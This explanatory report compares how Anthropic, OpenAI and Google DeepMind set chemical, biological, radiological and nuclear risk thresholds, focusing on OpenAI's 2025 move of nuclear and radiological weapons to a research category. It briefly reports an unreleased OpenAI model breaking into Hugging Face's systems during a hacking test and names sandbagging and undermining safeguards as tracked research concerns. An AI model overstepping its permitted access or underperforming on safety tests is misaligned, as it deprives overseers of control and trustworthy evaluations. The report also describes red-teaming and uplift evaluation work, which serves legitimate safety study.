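# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the boundaries of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

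## What are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear thresholds in AI safety frameworks?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they watch for in a model and the protections they will add if a model acquires one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in September 2023 and released version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a beta in December 2023 and released the second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose first version came out in May 2024 and current version, 3.1, in April 2026.

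The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover several dangers, including cyberattacks and the risk that a model might help someone make and use a weapon that can kill many people. For the weapons risk, the companies set thresholds, which are stated levels of AI capability that call for stronger protections. They disagree about which weapons the thresholds should cover.

The usual list is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, abbreviated CBRN. The abbreviation comes from military and emergency planning. Armed forces used to speak of NBC (nuclear, biological, chemical) and issued soldiers "NBC suits" against contamination. Planners added the R when they took up the threat of radiological weapons, and CBRN is now the common label among specialist military units and emergency managers. The grouping makes sense for people who must respond to an attack, because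 with any of these weapons they have to detect something they mostly cannot see, wear protective equipment, and decontaminate people and places.

OpenAI initially adopted the whole group, listing all four weapon classes as a single category in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, next to cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. But a company that wants to know whether its model could help an attacker has a different problem from an emergency manager's. It needs to know what stops people from making each weapon today, and the four classes have much less in common in that respect.

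### How the four weapon classes differ

Chemical weapons poison people. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so governments can control trade in them but cannot remove them from the market. Much of the relevant chemistry is also openly published. Because a poison does not multiply, the harm depends on how much is released and where. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

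Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, or toxins that organisms produce. Unlike the other three classes, some biological weapons can spread from person to person, so the size of the release doesn't limit the number of victims. OpenAI estimates that a new agent combining high mortality with easy transmission could cause millions of deaths. Anthrax, however, hardly spreads between people, so an anthrax attack is more like a chemical one. Governments restrict access to the most dangerous organisms, but much biological knowledge is public and ordinary laboratories own much of the equipment. Skill may be harder to acquire. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI hypothesises that a main bottleneck is laboratory work itself, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people gain through practice and seldom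 write down.

Radiological and nuclear weapons both involve radioactive material, but a radiological weapon only disperses it, without a nuclear explosion. The best-known form is the "dirty bomb", which scatters the material with a conventional explosive. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day, so the material is far easier to get than anything that could fuel a nuclear explosion. The likely result is contamination, fear and an expensive clean-up, with comparatively few deaths. A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of the scale. Scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine, four people died, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 people for contamination.

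A nuclear weapon produces a nuclear explosion, which can destroy a city. It needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), which is produced in large industrial plants that states run and guard. OpenAI notes that basic information about weapon design is public, but much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified. Fallout can drift far from the explosion, but like a chemical it does not reproduce.

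An attacker may lack materials, secret information or practical skill, depending on the weapon. A chatbot can explain why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply enriched uranium. A model's help might therefore matter a good deal for one class of weapon and very little for another, even where the second is more destructive.

### Uplift and baseline

The frameworks measure that help as uplift, which is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools the person is assumed to have without the model.

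Suppose ten people who have never baked try to make a soufflé with a cookbook and a search engine, and three succeed. Another ten beginners have the same tools plus an AI model that can look at a photograph of a collapsed attempt and explain what went wrong, and six succeed. The uplift is three extra successes in ten. If the second group is instead compared with beginners who have no cookbook, of whom perhaps one in ten succeeds, the uplift rises to five in ten, even though the model and the task are the same.

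A threshold that mentions uplift therefore means little without a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google's is a world without generative AI. For newly designed weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those from 2023.

All of these baselines lie in the past and exclude last year's model, so a new model that is no more helpful than last year's still counts as giving uplift. At a later stage, when Google judges whether the risk left after its protections is acceptable, it may take into account that another company already offers the same capability with weaker protections.

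### From a threat model to a safeguard

Each company starts from a threat model, a specific account of who could cause what harm, and by what route, with an AI model's help. For example, OpenAI describes an AI model that helps people with only basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, making attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups more likely and more frequent. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

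Google describes most plainly how a threat model leads to a threshold. It traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to lead to that harm. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added a lower Tracked Capability Level for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI uses two levels, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new danger without precedent.

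The companies test models on proxy tasks, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory procedure, because it would be unethical to let a model help build a real weapon. OpenAI decides beforehand which score on each automated test would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies, before making a recommendation to the company's leadership. Google sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the real ones to flag models that might cross a real threshold before the next full assessment.

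OpenAI used four tests to decide whether to treat GPT-6 Astra as having reached the High threshold for biological and chemical risks. One has 322 troubleshooting questions in virology. Human virologists averaged 22 percent, and OpenAI set the bar at 31 percent, roughly the level that one expert in five reaches. Astra scored 56 percent. Another test has 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with a bar of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper bound on what the model might know, which raised the score to 90 percent. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed the bar on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

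OpenAI made this decision as a precaution. Astra passed three tests, but the company considers two of them close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes between strong models. It also says that laboratory studies may yet change the conclusion. OpenAI had likewise applied the High safeguards when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a web browser and run code, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. A "High" classification therefore does not prove that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help.

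A model that crosses a threshold gets two kinds of protection. Safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, and include training it to refuse, monitoring conversations automatically, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Safeguards depend on security because a thief who has the weights can remove the refusals and run the model where nobody is monitoring. Anthropic first activated its package of both protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025, and promises to maintain or improve on it. The package includes classifiers (smaller programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security controls.

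At High, OpenAI requires the safeguards before it releases a model externally. At Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. This can disrupt development even when the evidence is preliminary. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks after a security incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

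### What it means to be inside or outside

As of December 2026, the three companies set these thresholds differently. OpenAI has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a Research Category, its term for an area still under study. Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and one for novel weapons, and both name only chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind puts all four weapon classes in one domain with a shared pair of thresholds.

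When a company's framework covers a weapon class, the company has committed to look for the capability, act on what it finds and, in most cases, tell the public. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results in each category it tracks and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes its models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains after its protections. Google's commitment is narrower. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with the relevant government authorities, and it may consider telling other outside organisations.

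A class of weapons outside the boundary may get little more than a refusal policy, a rule that the model should decline certain requests. OpenAI does somewhat more for nuclear and radiological weapons. It checks how well its models follow the refusal policy, and it has committed to further work on threat models and to consulting US national security officials. But it has not set a capability level for these weapons that would automatically require stronger protections.

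A refusal check shows whether the model declines when somebody asks for help with a weapon. It doesn't measure the model's capability, meaning how much it could help someone who got past the refusal or stole the weights. For the categories it tracks, OpenAI measures this capability by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

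## How did OpenAI narrow the category in 2025?

In the beta of its Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, and one category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In April 2025 the company kept thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and moved radiological and nuclear weapons to an area for further study. It announced another rewrite in August 2026 but had not published it by early December.

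### The single category of 2023

A model rated Low was about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model helped experts make a known weapon. A High model enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to make a weapon. A Critical model enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enabled anyone to make a known weapon, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

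OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if it rated Medium or below with its protections in place, and to continuing to develop it only if it rated High or below. Because the category covered chemical, biological, radiological "and/or" nuclear threats, substantial help with any one of them could raise the rating. Under this commitment, OpenAI could not have released a model that gave beginners real help towards a nuclear weapon until it had reduced that risk, even if the model was harmless in every other respect.

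OpenAI's reasons for the grouping were practical. It kept broad categories such as weapons and cybersecurity separate because abilities can improve at different speeds, each field needs its own specialists and tests, and narrow protections cause less disruption than broad ones. But the risks were also likely to interact, so OpenAI grouped some of them for "operational efficiencies" and "a relatively compact set" of categories. It did not argue that the four weapon classes pose similar problems for a company testing a chatbot. Its reasons for keeping categories separate also apply within the weapons category, since virology and nuclear physics tests need different specialists.

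The distinction OpenAI drew in 2025 already appeared in its 2023 explanations of the risk levels, though not in the thresholds themselves. It explained the High level by saying that weapons within reach of people with basic training would demand a forceful response, especially in biology and chemistry, where the materials are easier to get. Its example of a Critical threat was also biological.

While the single category lasted, OpenAI tested for nuclear and radiological risk. For o1, a reasoning model from 2024, it recruited nine specialists in these weapons, with experience in industry and government, to question a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. The specialists first learned the framework's four risk levels. But the published rating still combined all four weapon classes. In January 2025, the *o3-mini system card* rated that model Medium for the whole category,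 so readers could not tell from the rating alone whether it was based on the model's knowledge of biology or of something else.

In a progress report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was already working on a revised framework with refined thresholds and would publish it later that year.

### The five criteria

The second version followed on 15 April 2025. In it, OpenAI replaced the grouping by convenience with an explicit test. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based in part on a similar framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook:

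1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models) to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, people could not bring about the outcome as described, including its scale, its cost and the kind of attacker, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
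5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The fourth criterion covers known weapons when new people become able to make them. If a beginner could not have made a known biological weapon in 2021 but can now do so with a model's help, the outcome is net new.

OpenAI also made its definition of severe harm more exact. The beta put the human toll at "many individuals", while the new version puts it at thousands. The economic figure did not change. In the new version, OpenAI explains that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms.

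OpenAI then reorganized its list, keeping biological and chemical weapons together as a Tracked Category but making nuclear and radiological weapons one of five Research Categories. The company tests mainly for biology and uses the results as an indicator for both biological and chemical weapons. The other Tracked Categories are cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The other four Research Categories concern a model's own behavior, such as replicating without permission or sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests). OpenAI also removed persuasion, which was its own category in 2023, from the framework.

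OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria nuclear and radiological weapons failed to meet. The most likely is measurability, since OpenAI argues that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". It also mentions physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which relate more to whether a model's help could plausibly lead to a weapon. Severity was almost certainly not the reason, since a nuclear weapon can destroy a city.

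OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Tracked Categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Even a large danger can therefore remain in a Research Category because nobody has a good test for it.

OpenAI also changed the thresholds. It dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no part in its work. The High threshold now refers to "known biological or chemical threats", whereas the beta referred to all four weapon classes. A model that can complete the whole process of making a weapon without human intervention now reaches the Critical threshold only if the weapon is biological.

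### What each status commits OpenAI to

The two kinds of category lead to quite different amounts of work. For the weapon classes, OpenAI's commitments compare as follows:

| | Biological and chemical (Tracked) | Nuclear and radiological (Research) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | OpenAI maintains one, and its Safety Advisory Group approves it | OpenAI develops it further |
| Capability tests | At every covered release | OpenAI works towards rigorous tests, with no deadline |
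| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards | Compulsory before external release at High, and during development at Critical | A "potential response", which OpenAI would work out with the US government |
| Publication | Test results and the reasons for release, for major releases | Summaries of findings "where feasible" |
| Review | Periodic, or when OpenAI learns something significant | Periodic, after which the Safety Advisory Group may recommend changes |

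"Covered releases" include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer to outsiders. They also include any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it, and major changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. For each release, OpenAI's staff write a report on the model's capabilities. If the model has reached High, they write a second report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each one, and the evidence that it works. If a model reaches Critical in biology or chemistry, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified protections that would be adequate.

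OpenAI's Research Category for nuclear and radiological weapons consists mainly of a definition and a promised response. The definition covers a model's "ability to meaningfully counterfactually enable the creation of a radiological threat", where "counterfactually" means that the person could not have managed without the model. It also covers the ability to "enable or significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat". The definition ends with the condition "while remaining undetected", but it is unclear whether this also applies to radiological weapons. OpenAI gives no baseline year here and does not distinguish novices from experts, so the definition would need more work before it could serve as a threshold.

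OpenAI's promised response for nuclear and radiological weapons is to "heighten safeguards (and consider further actions) in consultation with appropriate US government actors", allowing for the difficulty of handling classified information. For autonomous replication, another Research Category, the response is to turn it into a Tracked Category. OpenAI does not promise this for nuclear and radiological weapons, although it says Research Categories in general may mature into tracked ones.

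Events in cybersecurity in 2026 illustrate how much can follow from tracked status. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Experts then tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had concluded that Astra was Critical, had delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the protections, and planned to limit access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

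If Astra had made an equally large advance in nuclear knowledge, the framework would not have required a capability test that could reveal it. If OpenAI had noticed the advance anyway, it would have had no threshold to apply and would have had to decide with the US government what to do.

### Reactions to the change

Few people outside OpenAI objected to the new treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported on the removal of persuasion and on the release rules. It said OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The framework is stricter on the last point. OpenAI may relax its protections in response to a rival only if it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.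 The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the narrowing in his review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He considered biology "by far the biggest of the four threats" and thought that nuclear and radiological weapons were still getting a proper share of attention. He strongly disliked the downgrading of autonomy and rejected the removal of persuasion. He also disagreed with the five criteria, because they confine the framework to dangers that OpenAI can name and measure in advance. He was thinking mainly of autonomous AI, but his objection also applies to nuclear weapons if OpenAI left them off the tracked list because it lacked a usable test.

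*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another close reading of the new version, expresses no opinion on the narrowing and welcomes the Research Categories as an addition. But it notes that OpenAI promises to publish test results only for Tracked Categories, and that it is unclear whether or when the company will measure the others, which include nuclear and radiological risks. Under the beta, outsiders at least got a combined rating that was supposed to account for nuclear and radiological weapons.

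The limits of models at the time help explain the mild reaction. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. Moving a weapon class from one list to the other did not change how the company had to handle any existing model. Biology's classification did affect a model a few months later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with High safeguards as a precaution.

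### The rewrite announced in 2026

When OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, it had no model at the Critical level in any category, and it said it expected to update the framework again before it had one. In May 2026 it issued its separate document on legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

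Two events then strained the framework in the summer of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of its hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The second event was early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

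On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. It wants to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release, and to better account for future models' capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023. The boundary between the weapon classes is newer, and OpenAI did not list it as a reason for the change.

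The announcement came amid a dispute over whether OpenAI still had its Preparedness team, which the beta had made responsible for maintaining the framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, calls Astra the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity "under our Preparedness Framework", meaning the April 2025 version. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but no update had appeared.

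OpenAI has since published two documents on related subjects. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, sets out early guidelines for the evidence the company should have before it continues a large training run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is an overview of the company's protections during research, internal use and public release. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), mentions classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and investigations after release that look for users who seek such help. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the only weapons in the summary's examples of misuse.

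Neither document is a new version of the Preparedness Framework or changes the status of any weapon class. The April 2025 division still stood in early December 2026. OpenAI could revisit it in the rewrite, but the aims it has announced so far concern cyberattacks and the behaviour of its own models.

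## Do OpenAI's reasons for setting nuclear and radiological risk apart hold up?

OpenAI gave its reasons in one paragraph of the April 2025 framework, and nearly all of them concern nuclear weapons. OpenAI argues in four steps:

1. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but making a weapon that works takes a great deal of further information and expertise, which is classified.
2. Anyone trying to build one also faces physical barriers, such as getting fissile material and specialised equipment.
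3. Because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.
4. Radiological weapons pose a "related but distinct" risk, and OpenAI's work on nuclear risk informs its work on them.

OpenAI also expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones and plans to give them priority in its research.

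Secrecy and physical barriers are relevant to plausibility, one of the five criteria for a Tracked Category, and the need for a classified setting is relevant to measurability, another of the five. The link between nuclear and radiological research isn't relevant to any of them. It explains how OpenAI divides up its research, not how dangerous a model's help with a radiological weapon would be.

xAI reasons similarly. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) states that the company does not test radiological or nuclear capabilities. It considers the risk of malicious use generally low because strong international regimes already work against the spread of weapons. xAI rated the same model's biology skills well above those of human experts. Both companies rely largely on government controls, which give them no information about their own models' capabilities.

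### Secrecy and materials

OpenAI is right that secrecy and scarce materials both make it harder to build a nuclear weapon. But the two barriers are not equally effective against an AI model that keeps improving.

A model trained on public text cannot reproduce classified documents, but it might infer some of their contents. Secrecy protects less as models get better at science, and in the same framework OpenAI said it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". The argument from secrecy was therefore stronger for the models of April 2025 than for those of late 2026.

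Access to materials is a stronger barrier. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, points out that governments tightly control fissile material and the plants that make it, which are expensive and hard to hide. A more capable chatbot would not change this, but it could teach some of the laboratory skills needed to make biological weapons.

This argument is strong for a small group starting from nothing, but weaker for a government that has nuclear plants and lacks experienced weapon designers, since a model might save its engineers time. OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk seems to cover this case, because it includes help that speeds up development. It also includes help with getting access to a nuclear threat, which could mean smuggling or theft. OpenAI doesn't say which of these users it has in mind.

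### What OpenAI could test without secrets

OpenAI is right that nobody can "fully" study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. But nobody can fully study biological weapons in a company laboratory either, and OpenAI relies on proxy tasks to assess that risk. The practical question is how closely an unclassified test can track the potential for severe harm.

OpenAI had some experience of this. In December 2024 it reported on the nine specialists who had questioned o1, and a month later it described a similar test of o3-mini in more detail. In the o3-mini test, ten specialists first took a 20-question quiz on the framework's risk levels, then talked to a version of the model without safety refusals. They looked for ways it could help create a nuclear or radiological weapon and rated each conversation on the framework's four-level scale.

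OpenAI reports that the specialists rated 61 of the 123 conversations Low and 54 Medium. They rated the other eight High at first, but further expert reviews lowered all eight to Medium or Low. OpenAI also gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version of o3-mini with safety training. The model mostly refused, and all its answers counted as Low.

OpenAI concluded that o3-mini could not meaningfully help anyone develop these weapons, but this covered only the version with safety training. For the version without refusals, the specialists had already rated 44 percent of the conversations Medium before the eight downgrades. In the framework at the time, Medium meant useful help to experts with a known weapon. The ratings show that specialists could tell more worrying answers from less worrying ones without using classified information, although they don't show that the model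 was dangerous.

OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mainly on topics relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons. The other has 87 harder questions that call for expert or tacit knowledge. By late February 2025, deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, had the best scores, with 77 percent on the general set and 74 percent on the harder one. These scores are hard to interpret because the GPT-4.5 card gives no human score for either set, although OpenAI did give a human average for its virology questions.

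OpenAI acknowledged these limits in its *Deep research System Card* and in the cards for o3-mini and GPT-4.5. It said that it used no classified information and could not assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

After the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's reporting followed the new categories. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under that framework, reports that the models did not reach High in any of the three Tracked Categories. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has sections on two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but none on nuclear and radiological weapons. For Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also gives capability levels only for the three Tracked Categories.

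OpenAI may still run the nuclear and radiological tests privately. In early 2025, it published imperfect results for three models within about a month. Models have improved a great deal since then, but readers of the 2026 cards can't follow the trend in the same way.

### Testing with the government

Anthropic had already started the kind of collaboration that OpenAI considered necessary. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models (trying to get dangerous answers out of them) in a secure environment.

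The partners then built a tool for monitoring users. NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's security classification low enough to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier for nuclear conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch on 21 August 2025.

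NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

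If the classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, made no other mistakes and got 3.8 percent of all prompts wrong, then about 73 percent of the 300 test prompts must have been harmful, and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent would have about a 9 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts, so the test doesn't rule out a rate that high.

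Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so false alarms matter much more there. Suppose 10,000 people talk to Claude about nuclear subjects and ten of them want help with a weapon. A classifier with the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of just 1 percent would catch nine or ten of those ten, but also flag about 100 innocent people.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussion of current events. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

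The partnership weakens OpenAI's argument in one respect, because government specialists can test a company's model against nuclear secrets and pass on whatever the law allows, without the company's staff reading those secrets. But the accuracy figures measure how well Anthropic can spot a worrying conversation, not how capable its model is. Anthropic published no findings from the year of red-teaming, so the public still does not know how much Claude without safeguards could help someone build a weapon.

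Relying on the government for tests could also delay releases. OpenAI tests its Tracked Categories at every covered release, now several times a year. If nuclear risk were a Tracked Category and the only good tests were classified, each release might have to wait for an agency with its own priorities to run them. OpenAI may mean this when it calls the area hard to study, but it does not say so.

OpenAI does have contacts suited to testing nuclear risk. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI calls it critical to support the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, with a careful review of each use. NNSA has announced a partnership that brings OpenAI's technology to a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by the three laboratories that develop and maintain US nuclear weapons. Giving scientists access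 doesn't test how much the model could help an attacker, but these laboratories already have the model and employ people qualified to run such a test.

### From nuclear to radiological weapons

OpenAI's argument is weakest in its last step, from nuclear weapons to radiological ones. A radiological weapon needs no fissile material, enrichment plant or secret design. Radioactive sources are already in civilian use, and much of the relevant literature is open. Each barrier that OpenAI describes is therefore either missing or much lower for radiological weapons.

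Two months before OpenAI cited the need for a classified setting, it was already testing radiological knowledge without one. It describes the subject of its 87 harder questions as "unclassified but potentially sensitive information". Only two of the listed topics, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are about making a nuclear weapon. Several others concern the misuse of radioactive material from medicine and industry.

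In May 2026 OpenAI repeated its reasons almost word for word in the document about its legal duties. It introduced them as applying to "nuclear and radiological threats", but it left out the sentence about nuclear work informing radiological work, and the remaining reasons are all about nuclear weapons.

A July 2026 study suggests that the omission matters. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unreleased model helped beginners plan attacks with each of the four weapon classes. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and the rest at Nemesys Insights, a firm with expertise in these weapons. The team recruited 527 people. Those assigned to radiological weapons had taken at least one college course that covered radiation but had not finished a physics degree.

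Some participants planned with only a search engine, some could use the model from the start, and some planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

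Only the radiological plans passed. For those made with the model's help, the lowest of the experts' average estimates were a 23 percent chance of carrying out the attack and a 21 percent chance of reaching its goal of at least 100 casualties. For biological plans, the figures were 7 and 2.6 percent, and biology also showed the least uplift of the four classes. Participants without the model could look things up but still did worse, so the open literature did not make the model redundant for radiological weapons in this study.

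The nuclear part of the study is less directly relevant to OpenAI's case because nobody tried to design or build a weapon. Participants played a smuggler trying to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border, and the model gave them no meaningful uplift. This result is mildly reassuring about help with access to nuclear material, but it doesn't show how much a model could help a team of engineers.

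These results are tentative because experts could not test the plans and had to guess how well they would work, and each weapon class had only one scenario. Before wider release, Amazon's team also trained the model on examples of the dangerous requests and updated the filter that screens its conversations. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. But the team knew where to add these protections because they had measured radiological uplift separately.

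A better defence than the one OpenAI gives is that radiological attacks would probably do too little harm to count as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of victims or vast economic damage, while the Amazon study set its threshold at 100 casualties and the accident in Goiânia killed four people. A model could therefore make a radiological attack noticeably easier without creating a risk of severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

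OpenAI comes close to this defence when it calls nuclear risks much more severe, but it never says that radiological weapons fall below the threshold for severe harm. Its choice of category suggests the opposite, because OpenAI reserves Research Categories for capabilities that could "cause or contribute to severe harm". By contrast, it removed persuasion from the framework for not fitting the criteria. If OpenAI thinks radiological weapons could cross the threshold, they would most likely do so through the economic damage from evacuations and a long clean-up, and OpenAI could publish an estimate of that damage.

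OpenAI can also point out that its models still refuse to help with weapons of any kind. The o3-mini results support this for early 2025, but more recent evidence is hard to find in the published figures. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that the strongest model avoided unsafe answers to deliberately difficult prompts about "violent illicit behavior" 93.4 percent of the time. The card's results for these prompts don't cover nuclear or radiological weapons separately, so outsiders can't check how reliably the models refuse to help with them.

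### The five criteria one by one

A Tracked Category has to meet all five criteria, so a weapon class that fails any one of them is left off the list. OpenAI assesses nuclear and radiological risk together, but the table separates them.

**Nuclear and radiological risk against OpenAI's criteria (author's analysis)**

| Criterion | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Weak for a small group without fissile material, stronger for a state that has some | A model can improve an attack plan, but the path to severe harm is uncertain |
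| Measurable | Partly; a fuller test needs a government partner | Largely, with unclassified questions and controlled studies |
| Severe | Clearly met | Doubtful for deaths and injuries, possible for economic damage |
| Net new | Met if a model put a weapon within reach of new people or made one much cheaper; no public evidence of this so far | Possibly met; beginners with a model planned better than beginners with a search engine |
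| Instantaneous or irremediable | Clearly met | Probably met, since people would feel the effects at once |

OpenAI can defend leaving both nuclear and radiological weapons off its tracked list, but it needs different reasons for each, and the reasons it published fit only nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are easily destructive enough to qualify, but a company has trouble measuring how much its model helps with them. Radiological weapons may do too little harm to qualify, though companies can measure a model's help with them fairly well.

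For nuclear weapons, OpenAI's most useful next step would be to arrange regular classified testing with the Department of Energy, with at least a public statement of whether a model had crossed an agreed line. For radiological weapons, OpenAI could act without waiting for the government. It could publish new scores on its existing set of questions, along with an estimate of the worst realistic damage. If that estimate stayed below its definition of severe harm, OpenAI would have a sound reason for not tracking radiological weapons.

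### What weapons specialists recommend

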